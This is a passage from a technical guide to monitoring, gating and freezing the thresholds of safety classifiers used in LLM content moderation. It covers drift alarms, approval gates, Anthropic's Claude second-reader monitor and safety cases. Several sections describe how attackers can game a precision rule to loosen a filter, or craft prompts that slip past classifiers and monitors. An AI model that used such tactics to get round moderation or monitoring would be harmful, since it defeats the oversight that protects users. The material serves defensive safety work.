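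The *effective sample size*, a common check that estimates how many equally weighted items the sample is worth, made the failure harder to notice. It was 300 out of a possible 300, which normally looks healthy but here meant that the method had changed nothing. An operator should therefore also log the share of weights at the minimum.

Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before computing the weights raised the share of sets containing the right label on real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't test this on the other kinds of change. The old prompts in this test were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the exact figures may not hold for traffic that contains both.

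### Combining human and model labels

A language model can label far more traffic than reviewers can, but its labels may be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small set of human labels to correct many model labels. In its simplest form, the estimate for each batch is

average model label on unreviewed items + (average human label − average model label on reviewed items)

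Suppose reviewers label a random 200 of the 2,361 requests a day that score between 2 and 3. The model marks 23 of the 200 as harmful and the reviewers mark 21, so the model overestimates the harmful share by one percentage point. It marks 10.6% of the other 2,161 as harmful, so the corrected estimate is 10.6% − 1.0% = 9.6%, close to the true 10.2%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the model agrees with the reviewers. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests in this range and wrongly marks 1% of the benign ones, the standard error falls from 2.1 points with human labels alone to about 1.1. Quadrupling the number of human labels would give about the same reduction. If the model catches 90% and wrongly marks 6%, the standard error falls only to 1.9. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because its average error can be measured on the reviewed items. This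 holds even if the model starts making new kinds of mistakes, as long as reviewers keep labelling a random sample of current traffic. To limit the damage from a poor model, the full method multiplies the model labels by a weight, which must be chosen using only earlier batches.

The alarm compares the average loss since monitoring began with the loss under normal conditions. It goes off when a lower bound on the average loss exceeds an upper bound on the normal loss by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so the operator can check it as often as they like.

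Because the average covers the whole history, old data can delay the alarm. *Monitors*, a documentation page for GLIDE, a Python library that implements the method, warns that the delay grows with the length of the preceding stable period. Suppose the miss rate jumps from 31% to 45%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The average passes 36% in the third bad week if the stable period lasted four weeks, but takes 29 weeks if it lasted a year, even before allowing for sampling error. *Monitors* suggests averaging only the most recent batches.

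The method monitors the average loss over all items, whereas recall is the share of harmful items the classifier catches. If twice as many people sent the usual harmful requests, an operator monitoring misses per request would get an alarm even though recall had not changed. That alarm might still be useful, since more harm is getting through, but it doesn't show that the threshold is wrong.

### One false-alarm budget for a changing system

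Each new threshold changes the system the operator is monitoring. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) addresses this problem for question-answering services whose operators replace the model or reset the threshold. Such a service returns a set of possible answers, and a set that omits the right answer counts as a miss.

The operator chooses the new configuration before drawing fresh labelled questions to calibrate it. Those questions give an upper bound on the miss rate, called the allowance. With 100 questions and a target miss rate of 10%, the allowance might be 17.5%. Each bound has some chance of being wrong, and a single error budget limits the total of these chances over the whole deployment. Every calibration attempt uses part of that budget, even if the operator discards the result.

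The monitor works like the gambler described earlier, who bets that misses are more frequent than the allowance permits:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (miss − allowance))

Here "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct set. With a bet of 1 and an allowance of 17.5%, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.825 and a correct set multiplies it by 0.825. If the true miss rate is 30%, the wealth reaches 40 units after about 80 questions. An alarm set at 40 units limits the chance that the betting causes a false alarm to 2.5%. The wealth carries over when the operator changes the system, so evidence gathered under earlier thresholds still counts.

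Dubey and Huo tested this by replaying a language model's answers to a benchmark, with a total false-alarm budget of 5%. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where a separate audit had judged the change harmful, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. When they replaced the model with a worse one, fresh calibration kept the miss rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target, whereas calibrating on the old model's scores let it rise to 15.4%.

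Applying this method to a precision rule that updates daily would take a lot of labeling. At 1% prevalence, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 random requests to find 100 harmful ones for each new threshold. The error budget would also have to be split across many updates. One of the schedules that Dubey and Huo give for an unlimited number of changes makes the r-th attempt's share proportional to 1/r². With a calibration budget of 2.5%, the allowance from a 100-item sample would be about 17% at the first update and 29% at the hundredth. With a bound that loose, recall could fall a long way before the alarm went off. The method is much better suited to a threshold that changes a few times a year. It also needs a confirmed answer for every item it uses, which in moderation means human labels on a sample that includes unflagged requests.

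### Anthropic's second reader

Since June 2026, Anthropic has run a monitor on much of the traffic its blocking classifiers let through. After Claude answers, the system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation was potentially harmful. According to Business Today, the assessment can include a reason, a type of harm, a priority and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything, but it can send a conversation for further investigation.

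Because Claude has already processed the conversation, each check adds only about ten tokens (short pieces of text) and less than 2% to computing costs, compared with about 24% for an earlier safeguard, according to Anthropic's figures as reported in Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. When researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, Claude still detected 90% of those threats.

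On Fable 5, the monitor finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate is 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both miss, and true recall could be lower.

Even so, a monitor with these error rates could make audits much more efficient. In the running example, 309 harmful and 98,866 benign requests go unflagged each day. If the second reader marked 78% of the harmful ones and 1% of the benign ones, it would mark about 1,230 requests. Of these, 241 would be harmful, or about one in five, compared with one in 320 among all unflagged requests. The true yield would probably be lower, because requests that get past one classifier are often harder for another to recognise.

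An operator could also use the second reader's verdicts as the model labels in Zhang and colleagues' method. Reviewers would still have to sample some requests that neither system marked, to find the ones that both missed. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor may miss harmful activity when users try to get around its safeguards. The second reader's standards may also shift when a new Claude model replaces the old one, so the log should record its version along with the classifier's.

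## How to test and approve a threshold change

Monitoring can show that a threshold is in the wrong place, but someone still has to choose a new one and decide whether to use it. A precision rule does both at once, because whatever value it calculates goes live. A *gate* separates the two by requiring a proposed threshold to pass a test before it affects any user, whether the proposal came from a precision rule, a cost calculation or an engineer.

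### The steps of a gate

Suppose the operator in the running example decides at launch that recall must be at least 60% and the false positive rate at most 0.5%. On launch traffic, thresholds from 2.58 to 3.24 meet both limits. Each later change goes through six steps:

1. Choose a new threshold using one set of labels.
2. Estimate its recall and false positive rate on fresh labels from a random sample of recent traffic, including unflagged requests.
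3. Reject it unless the lower confidence bound on recall is at least 60% and the upper bound on the false positive rate is at most 0.5%.
4. Run it silently, logging what it would have flagged while the old threshold still decides.
5. Apply it to a small share of users, then to everyone.
6. Keep the old threshold and its classifier version ready to restore, with the conditions for restoring them written down in advance.

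The test needs fresh labels because a threshold looks better than it is on the labels used to choose it. If the operator picks the highest threshold with a measured recall of 60%, its true recall is below 60% about half the time.

The silent run catches faults that a test on labeled data can't, such as a new threshold paired with the wrong classifier version. It can't show how users will react, so the operator uses the partial release to look for a jump in complaints or retries. The operator should assign the new threshold by user, not by request, since otherwise someone whose request is blocked could resend it and have it judged by the old threshold. With 5% of users, the new threshold would receive only about 50 harmful requests a day. Even if reviewers found all of them, a day's estimate of recall would typically be off by 6.5 percentage points. The operator therefore has to determine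 whether recall is acceptable before the partial release starts.

Anulum's *Adaptive Threshold Learning* documents a software tool that covers part of this process. The tool replays labelled scores against a list of candidate thresholds and recommends one, along with a threshold to return to if the change goes wrong. It never changes the live setting, and a person has to approve the recommendation.

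The tool has no separate test set, requires at least 20 labels by default, and limits the two error rates only if the operator sets those limits. Its high scores mean an item is acceptable, the opposite of a safety classifier's. An operator who copied the example in the documentation would allow the system to reject at most 5% of acceptable items but would set no limit on how many unacceptable ones get through.

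### Case B at the gate

In case B, where users reword their harmful requests, the precision rule proposes raising the threshold from 3.0 to 3.38. One day of audit labels is enough to reject this. Reviewers label all 442 flagged requests and find 308 harmful ones, of which 189 score at least 3.38. They also label 500 of the requests that score between 2 and 3 and find 77 harmful ones, which stand for about 385. The day's traffic therefore contained about 693 harmful requests, not counting any that scored below 2:

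recall at 3.38 ≤ 189 / (308 + 385) = 27%

Allowing for sampling error, this figure could be as high as about 31%, still far below the 60% floor. Including the requests that scored below 2 would lower it, and true recall is 19%. The proposal's false positive rate of 0.04% is well within the other limit, so an approval test that checked only false positives would have passed it.

It takes much longer to approve a good change than to reject a bad one. Suppose traffic is as it was at launch and the operator wants to raise the threshold from 3.0 to 3.1, where true recall is 65.5%. To show that recall is above 60%, the operator has to rule out many misses among the lowest scores, where harmful requests are rare. After a week at 500 labels a day, reviewers have typically found two harmful requests among the 3,500 they labelled in that range. If the operator takes each estimated count at the unfavourable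 end of its 95% range, the lower bound on recall is about 58% at that point, so the change fails until more labels raise the bound, which reaches about 62% after a month.

Labelling more low-scoring requests each day would shorten the wait. An operator who wants to recheck daily until the change passes needs the wider confidence sequences described earlier.

### When no threshold passes

Rejecting 3.38 in case B leaves the threshold at 3.0, where recall is only 31%, also below the floor. To bring recall back to 60%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 2.25, which would flag about 1,200 benign requests a day, a false positive rate of 1.2% and more than twice the limit. No threshold meets both limits, so besides accepting or rejecting proposals, the gate should be able to report that the classifier can no longer meet its requirements. People should then retrain it or decide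 which limit to relax in the meantime.

The precision rule has no such outcome. In the earlier case of a narrower policy, it simply stayed at its upper limit.

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, set a rule for choosing a threshold before seeing any labels. The task was to remove maths problems from AI training data if they duplicated problems in the tests used to evaluate the models. A similarity score flagged likely duplicates. Xin fixed five candidate thresholds and committed to the lowest one with a precision of at least 90%, counting every uncertain case as a mistake. If none qualified, Xin would report that and choose no threshold.

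None of the five candidate thresholds met the precision target set in advance. On the 448 labelled pairs set aside for the choice, the best candidate had a precision of 21%. On 146 pairs from other sources, the best reached 78%, and the strictest threshold did worse than the next strictest. The task is very different from safety classification, and a precision target doesn't account for misses. But committing to the target beforehand made it harder to settle for the best of the five or lower the target after seeing the results.

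### Small losses that add up

Many approval gates compare a new version with the current one and allow a small loss. Suppose the operator accepts any threshold change that lowers recall by no more than 2 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 3.0 to 3.05 lowers recall by 1.8 points and slightly reduces mistaken flags, so it passes. Each of the next nine increases of 0.05 also passes, so the slow rise to 3.5 described earlier would get through this gate. Ten updates that are each allowed to lower recall by 2 points can lower it by up to 20 points in total.

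A new drug can win approval by being shown to be not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the latest one approved, the standard can slip a little each time, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software. They simulated a developer who keeps proposing new versions and a policy that automatically approves or rejects each one. A version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (recall) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) was more than 5 points below the comparison version's, and at least one was higher.

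In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. Each proposal looks like a fair trade, but two in a row leave both measures lower. In another simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives average sensitivity at the end of each:

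| Compare each proposal with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (keep the original) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All earlier approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the last approved one lost about 7 points of sensitivity and about as much specificity in the first simulation. Comparing with the original version prevented most of that loss. But once the software had improved, later versions could get worse again and still be approved, as long as they beat a weak original. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with every version approved so far, and limiting the total chance of a wrong approval over a series of decisions. This did well in both simulations.

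The stricter policy is slower to approve good changes. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, it approved fewer of them than the policy that compared proposals only with the original. Sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under the stricter policy, compared with 77.9% under the other. Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly. They suggest a thorough human review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

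Changing traffic is a more serious problem for moderation. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such controls limit errors only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues had already simulated a case where the better of two versions kept changing. Their strict policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original.

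The simplest protection for a threshold is an absolute limit, such as the 60% recall floor, because it doesn't move when the operator approves a change. In the example of ten small rises, this floor would stop the threshold at 3.2, after the fourth rise. An operator who also wants to protect improvements can test each proposal against earlier approved settings, using the same recent labels for all of them so that a change in traffic doesn't distort the comparison.

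### A repair loop for safety classifiers

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a gate on safety classifiers. The gate leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small model that uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each decision is wrong. If that probability is above 50%, the gate reverses the decision.

The method uses separate estimators for passed and blocked items because the signs of a wrongly passed harmful item differ from those of a wrongly blocked harmless one. Separate estimators matched the operator's policy more often than a shared one in all 60 comparisons. Across six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items the classifier had missed, but in three of the combinations it also blocked more harmless items. The labels came from a language model applying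 a written policy, and they matched human labels about 92% to 93% of the time.

The same estimates drive an alarm that needs no labels. It counts doubtful decisions separately for passed and blocked items, and goes off when either count stays above its normal rate. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on Llama Guard 3 by slowly mixing in items from a category of harm that the estimators had never seen. They ran the test ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. In the running example, all harmful requests together make up only 1% of traffic, so a new category could go unnoticed for a long time. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A simpler alarm of the kind Leong tested, which compares score distributions, also detected the new category in all 100 runs, slightly later but with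 no false alarms.

After an alarm, the system tries to repair the estimators:

1. Label 300 recent items and retrain the estimators with them.
2. Test the result on another 300 labelled items, none of which the training used.
3. Accept it if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the change, and the share of harmless items blocked is at most 5 points above.
4. If it fails, label 300 more items and try again, up to four attempts in all.
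5. If every attempt fails, pass the case on for further training of the classifier itself.

The repair passed in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, and used a median of 600 labels. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the budget and continued labelling until the dataset ran out of suitable items, 87 passed. The other 13 still failed with 1,817 to 3,720 labels.

Recall rose in 44 of the 79 episodes in which the repair passed the test, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. In the 35 episodes where recall did not rise, the old estimators already met the recall standard on the same test items. The alarm had correctly detected new traffic, but by this measure there was little to repair.

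The gate is also noisy because it compares measured recall with the limit without requiring a confidence bound. One of the 300-item test sets had only 47 harmful items. If recall was 81% before the change, a repair that left true recall 10 points lower would pass such a test about one time in four, and a perfect repair would fail about one time in six. Repeated attempts on the same test items give a bad repair more chances to pass. Sandoval and Topcu report one episode that failed thirteen attempts in a row. They then trained the classifier further, which solved the problem. But the original classifier with refitted estimators also met the standard on a larger test of 2,820 items, so the extra training may not have been needed.

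Repeated repairs also risk bio-creep, because each accepted repair's measured recall becomes the standard for the next. In five longer runs, Sandoval and Topcu introduced one campaign after another, and the longest run had four accepted repairs. With a tolerance of 5 points each, four repairs could together lower measured recall by up to 20 points without failing a test. Testing each repair against the original standard as well as the latest one would prevent this.

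The alarm's reference traffic also changes over time. Two of the five runs ended when a new campaign set off no alarm. By then, material from earlier campaigns made up 54% of the reference traffic in one run and 43% in the other. Without an alarm there were no labels, so nobody could tell whether the new campaign was doing harm. A periodic audit that doesn't wait for an alarm would provide those labels.

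These results all come from simulated campaigns in English, with single exchanges between a user and a model. The repair loop ran on only one classifier and one dataset, and it requires access to the classifier's internal state, which developers who rent a classifier don't have.

### Cheap updates only under a risk limit

A gate can also limit which kinds of response are allowed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) presents *Drift2Act*, a system that labels a random sample of recent items and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is at or below a limit, the system may make minor changes, such as recalibrating the scores or adapting the model to recent inputs. Once the bound exceeds the limit, the system hands decisions to people and schedules a return to an earlier version or a full retraining. A waiting period between these larger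 steps stops it from retraining repeatedly.

The tests used streams of images, including tissue slides from different hospitals, with an error limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. On the hospital stream, the system with the bound never exceeded the limit. The same system without the bound exceeded it at 7 time steps, and a system that only raised alarms exceeded it at 46. On a stream that moved between sketches, paintings and photographs, the system with the bound exceeded the limit at 1 time step, the one without it at 11, and the alarm-only system at 63. The bound raised total costs by about a third, but they were still less than half those of a system that adapted its model continuously.

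The bound requires many labels. By the paper's formula, 100 error-free labels give an upper bound of about 26%, which is over the 20% limit. Getting under the limit takes about 180 error-free labels at the first step and more at later steps, because the method divides its allowance for error across all the steps. When labels are scarce, the system stays within its limit by handing work to people, but a moderation team with a backlog may be unable to take on that work.

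The overall error rate is also the wrong measure for moderation, for the same reason as accuracy. In case B, raising the threshold from 3.0 to 3.38 increases the error rate only from 0.83% to 0.85%, while recall falls from 31% to 19%. A safety classifier would need a bound on recall instead.

### Planned changes in law

Medical regulators have had to decide how software can keep changing after they approve it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, their possible effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

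The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) summarises what a plan should contain. It should state whether changes happen automatically or by hand, whether they apply everywhere or only at some sites, and how often they may occur. The manufacturer should keep test data separate, set acceptance criteria in advance, and say when it will return to the old version. It should also check that a change intended to improve one measure doesn't make others worse. For a threshold change meant to raise precision, that check would include recall.

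The guidance applies to medical devices that use AI, across the three main routes to the US market: clearance for devices similar to existing ones, classification for new types of device, and full approval for the riskiest devices. According to FDA slides, the plans are optional. Feng and colleagues describe one product whose threshold matters in this way, software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist.

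Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar provision. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market and again after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. It is debatable whether a system that adjusts only a threshold "continues to learn".

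Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The label loop described earlier is one example, and auditing unflagged items is one way to counter it.

The Act's high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used in listed areas such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. A chatbot's or social network's safety classifier isn't itself on those lists, though it could be part of a system that is, such as a hiring tool. The FDA's guidance doesn't apply to it either, unless it is part of a medical device.

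## When a threshold should be frozen

A gate tests each proposed threshold, but sometimes the data behind every proposal are poor, or raising the threshold would do more harm than waiting. The operator can then freeze the threshold to prevent the automatic rule from changing it for a time.

### What a freeze stops

Freezing a threshold stops only the rule that adjusts it. Reviewers keep labelling, the log still records what the rule would have proposed, and staff still respond to incidents. People can also still change the threshold by putting a new value through the gate.

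Software teams use a similar arrangement for new releases. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* defines a service's error budget as the amount of failure its target allows, so a service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time has a budget of 0.01%. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget in the last four weeks halts all releases except top-priority and security fixes until the service meets its target again. A team's own releases can cause outages, so halting them removes one source of failure. Freezing a threshold prevents only the errors that the rule would have caused, and the traffic can still change.

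A full freeze stops all automatic changes to the threshold. A one-way freeze lets the rule lower the threshold but not raise it, so the system can flag more but not less. This is safer when misses are the main worry, but random error then steadily lowers the threshold, because the rule can't raise it again. In the running example, suppose the rule updates on 50 fresh labels with a step size of 1. Even if the traffic stays the same, random error would lower the threshold from 3.0 to about 2.8 in 30 updates, adding about 120 mistaken flags a day. A one-way freeze should therefore be short and needs a lower limit on the threshold.

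An operator can also freeze the threshold for one category of harm and let the rule keep adjusting the others, provided each category has its own threshold and labels. OpenAI's moderation model scores 13 categories separately, and its accuracy varies widely among them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, of 0.64 for threatening harassment and 0.95 for sexual content, the lowest and highest of the categories. Part of that gap may reflect how common each category was in the test data.

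### The case for freezing

The argument has three premises:

1. The rule improves the threshold only if its measurements are accurate and it responds correctly to whatever caused them to change.
2. In some periods the operator already knows that one of these conditions fails or is in doubt, for example because reviewers have just received new guidelines.
3. A wrong rise is harder to correct than a late one, because requests that the system stops flagging no longer get labels.

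If all three premises hold, the operator should stop the rule during those periods. The third premise is the weakest, because an operator who audits enough unflagged requests will still get labels after the threshold wrongly rises, and so has less reason to freeze it.

The main objection to freezing a threshold is that error rates can still change. In case A, where harmful traffic becomes rarer, keeping the threshold at 3.0 holds recall at 69%, but precision falls to 56%. The number of mistaken flags hardly changes, so harmless users are no worse off, but the operator gives up a better threshold. Other changes do more damage; for example, if a new classifier version adds 0.5 to every score, a threshold frozen at 3.0 flags 615 benign requests a day instead of 134.

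The evidence behind a frozen system also goes out of date. According to OpenAI's June 2026 document, the evaluations of its moderation model date from the model's release in September 2024 and don't cover newer datasets.

Whether to freeze therefore depends on how likely the rule is to be wrong and how much its mistakes cost. Suppose precision falls from 84% to 70%, and there are only two possible causes: either harmful requests have dropped to 446 a day, or users have reworded them as in case B. Count a mistaken flag as a loss of 1 and a miss as 1.25. If harmful requests have dropped, freezing at 3.0 costs about 24 a day more than following the rule. If users have reworded them, following the rule costs about 51 a day more than freezing. Freezing is the better bet if the probability of rewording is above

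24 / (24 + 51) = 32%

For an operator who considers a miss as bad as ten mistaken flags and starts from a threshold of 2.41, the same calculation gives about 8%. That operator should freeze the threshold on a modest suspicion of rewording. But the losses accumulate daily, so the freeze should last only until the operator finds the cause.

Traffic can shift without making a frozen threshold a bad one. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) presents RADAR, a test of whether a decision made on old data is still close to the best one. It first infers from the original decision what the decision-maker must have valued, much as a threshold of 3.0 implies that a miss counts as much as 1.25 mistaken flags. It then approximates the best decision for the new data and estimates, on held-out data, how much worse the old decision is. By that standard, a threshold of 3.0 is out of date in case A but not in case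 B. The test compares decisions, so a good result doesn't mean that the classifier is good enough.

### Evidence for a single fixed threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested how well one unchanging threshold works. Their monitor checks a language model's output while the model is still producing it. After each step, which may be a word, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, a second model scores how safe the output is so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below the threshold. (High scores mean safe, the reverse of the running example.)

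They set the threshold once, on labelled examples, to keep the share of safe outputs that cause an alarm below a chosen limit. One version controls this share on average. With n safe examples, it picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 199 safe examples and a 5% limit, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms. The other version is stricter because it requires an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate to stay within the limit.

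Schirmer and colleagues compared these with two versions of a more complex monitor, the e-valuator. It trains a separate estimator for each step and accumulates evidence that the scores so far look more like those of unsafe outputs than safe ones. The first version raises an alarm when the evidence reaches a fixed level, like the gambler described earlier. The second uses extra safe examples to find a lower level that should still keep false alarms within the limit.

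The first test used maths problems, where a wrong answer counted as unsafe. The answers came from two models, one that solved 90% of the problems and one that solved 26%. Both fixed thresholds stayed within their limits, while the first e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on the weaker model. The e-valuators caught more wrong answers overall, but much later than the fixed thresholds, which typically raised the alarm about halfway through an answer.

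On harmful content, the quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. With a scoring model trained for the dataset, the fixed thresholds caught nearly all harmful outputs, more than the e-valuators did. When Llama Guard scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, the second e-valuator did best but caught less than 80%. In a test on maths, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model with the generating model's own word probabilities, which required no extra computation. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

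These results support trying a carefully calibrated fixed threshold before building anything more elaborate. They provide little evidence about how long to keep it. The guarantees apply only when new data resemble the calibration data, and the experiments didn't include a shift in traffic or a threshold that adapts from day to day.

### Full freezes for unreliable measurements

When the operator can't trust measured precision, a move in either direction may be wrong, so the freeze should be full.

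The simplest reason to freeze a threshold is that there are too few labels. Suppose the operator needs to know the classifier's precision to within 5 percentage points, which takes about 207 labels if precision is about 84%. A language that gets ten labels a day needs three weeks to reach that number, and its threshold should stay frozen until then. The operator should choose the required number of labels in advance, so that the freeze doesn't end on the first day the estimate happens to look good.

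A new classifier version should also trigger a freeze, because the same threshold may now flag different requests. Developers who rent a classifier may not know when its version changes. The examples in OpenAI's guide call a model named "omni-moderation-latest", which can change even if the developer's code stays the same. Rescoring a reference set every day would reveal the change. The freeze ends once the operator has found a threshold for the new version that passes the gate and removed the old version's flags from the window.

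New reviewer guidelines change the labels instead of the scores. Reviewers can measure the effect by relabeling a sample of old flags under the new guidelines. The freeze can end once the window contains only labels made under the new guidelines and someone has decided whether the old precision target still makes sense.

Labelling can also break unintentionally. If a backlog builds up and reviewers start with the highest scores, they may have labelled only flags above 3.5. Measured precision is then 96%, and the rule lowers the threshold by 0.12 in a single update. A long enough labelling delay also justifies a freeze, because it makes the threshold swing indefinitely.

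A language model used as a labeller can fail if it reasons before answering. Leong found that such models can use up their output limit on hidden reasoning and return an empty response, which the software records as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three of these models returned no valid scores on 100 prompts each. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score on half of the harmless prompts, and about 117 on half of the harmful prompts with an attack suffix. A limit between those figures would therefore lose valid scores on more of the harmful prompts than the harmless ones. If the default score means "safe", correct flags are counted as mistakes, and a precision rule raises the threshold in response.

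A labelling freeze should end when reviewers have cleared the backlog, missing labels count as missing, and a second reviewer agrees with the labels on a random sample.

Some harms are so rare that operators can never use windowed precision to set the threshold. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks serious help with a biological weapon, and the operator uses a threshold of 1.75 to catch nearly all of them. The classifier flags about 4,000 requests a day. Reviewers label 500 of these each day and find a harmful one about once every eight days, so measured precision is 0% on most days and 0.2% on the others. A rule with any ordinary precision target would raise the threshold to its limit.

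For these harms the automatic rule should stay off. People can set the threshold using harmful examples written by experts, and change it when new tests justify it. The formula that Schirmer and colleagues used also works for misses. It requires at least 19 harmful examples for a 5% limit on misses and 99 for a 1% limit, even if the classifier catches every one. The guarantee also requires the experts' examples to resemble what real attackers send, which is hard to establish.

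### One-way freezes when only a rise is dangerous

In other situations the labels are sound but the operator has a particular reason not to flag less.

One reason to freeze a threshold is an alarm that nobody can yet explain. Lowering the threshold produces more labels, which may help to find the cause, while raising it removes some. During the freeze, the alarm's reference sample should also stay fixed, so that it doesn't come to include the change being investigated. The freeze ends when labels from flagged and unflagged requests support one explanation. If they haven't done so by a set date, people should choose a threshold themselves and put it through the gate.

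A suspected attack is a stronger reason to freeze the threshold, because an attacker can use the precision rule to loosen the filter. Harmless requests that look dangerous cause mistaken flags, which lower precision and so raise the threshold. In the running example, 72 such requests a day that score above 3.5 are enough to raise the threshold from 3.0 to 3.5. A one-way freeze prevents this. The attacker could still send obviously harmful requests to raise precision, which would lower the threshold and make the system flag more harmless users. This is another reason to set a lower limit on the threshold.

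Comparing two classifiers can help confirm an attack. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 prompts that an attack had made look safe to another classifier, DeBERTa. But agreement between classifiers doesn't show that an attack is over. In a different test, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got both to give low scores to 11 of 20 prompts. A week without signs of an attack doesn't prove much either, because attackers can wait. Better evidence is that a retrained classifier catches the attack's own prompts, that the window no longer contains the attackers' requests, and that audits find no more misses than before.

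Finally, a threshold should be frozen when an evaluation relied on its stated value. Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one for a hypothetical chatbot. The developer measures how long a red team, people hired to get around the safeguards, takes to get answers to harmful requests. A model then converts those times into an estimate of how much the chatbot helps novices cause large-scale harm.

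The argument depends on the claims that the safeguards the red team faced were no stronger than the ones in use, and that the developer will maintain or improve its safeguards. If a rule later raises the threshold from 3.0 to 3.5, a request that scored 3.2 and was blocked in the test will get through in deployment, and both claims become false. Lowering the threshold keeps both claims true, so the freeze only needs to prevent increases.

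Freezing the threshold alone may not be enough, because the developer in the example also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks, and a threshold of 3.0 may not block the same requests after retraining. A safety case should therefore state the recall on a reference set as well as the threshold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses a related problem: a model that learns from its users is no longer the model that evaluators tested. It suggests limiting how far a system may move from its evaluated state and requiring a new evaluation beyond that limit. Nobody has a mature way to set such a limit for a model's internal weights, but for a threshold it could be a minimum recall on the reference set.

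This kind of freeze ends when a new evaluation at the proposed threshold puts the estimated risk below the limit. The freeze must not delay a response to new attacks. Clymer and colleagues give the developer a month, a period they call arbitrary, to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access after learning that risk is heading above the limit. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to cross the limit after an attack defeated all the safeguards, but they note that a month would be too slow for faster kinds of harm.

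### Ending a freeze

A badly chosen exit condition can keep a freeze in place long after its cause has gone. Google Cloud (2018) points out that if an outage uses up a month's error budget in one day, a policy based on a rolling month freezes releases for a month, which may be unacceptable. A moderation team that waits for 30-day average precision to recover has the same problem. After ten days at 70%, the average stays below 84% until the last bad day leaves the window, even if the team fixes the cause on day 11. Measuring only traffic that arrived after the fix is better. Google Cloud also suggests keeping the freeze until a service has regained about 20% of its budget, so that one small failure doesn't restart it.

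Stable measurements are weak evidence that a threshold is right. Kalantari and colleagues' system for detecting risky driving stops adjusting its threshold when the standard deviation of recent *regret* drops below a small tolerance. Regret is the amount by which the current score, which combines accuracy and F1, falls short of the best so far. This rule prevents endless small adjustments, but regret can be steady without being low. If the best score was 0.90 and every recent score is 0.70, regret is 0.20 each time, its standard deviation is zero, and the system stops adjusting at a poor setting.

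The driving threshold also helps define which episodes count as risky, so moving it changes the labels used to score the models. Kalantari and colleagues tested the whole system on recorded data from Belgian drivers, and the results don't show how much the stopping rule contributed. They held the final threshold for the models' combined output fixed during testing.

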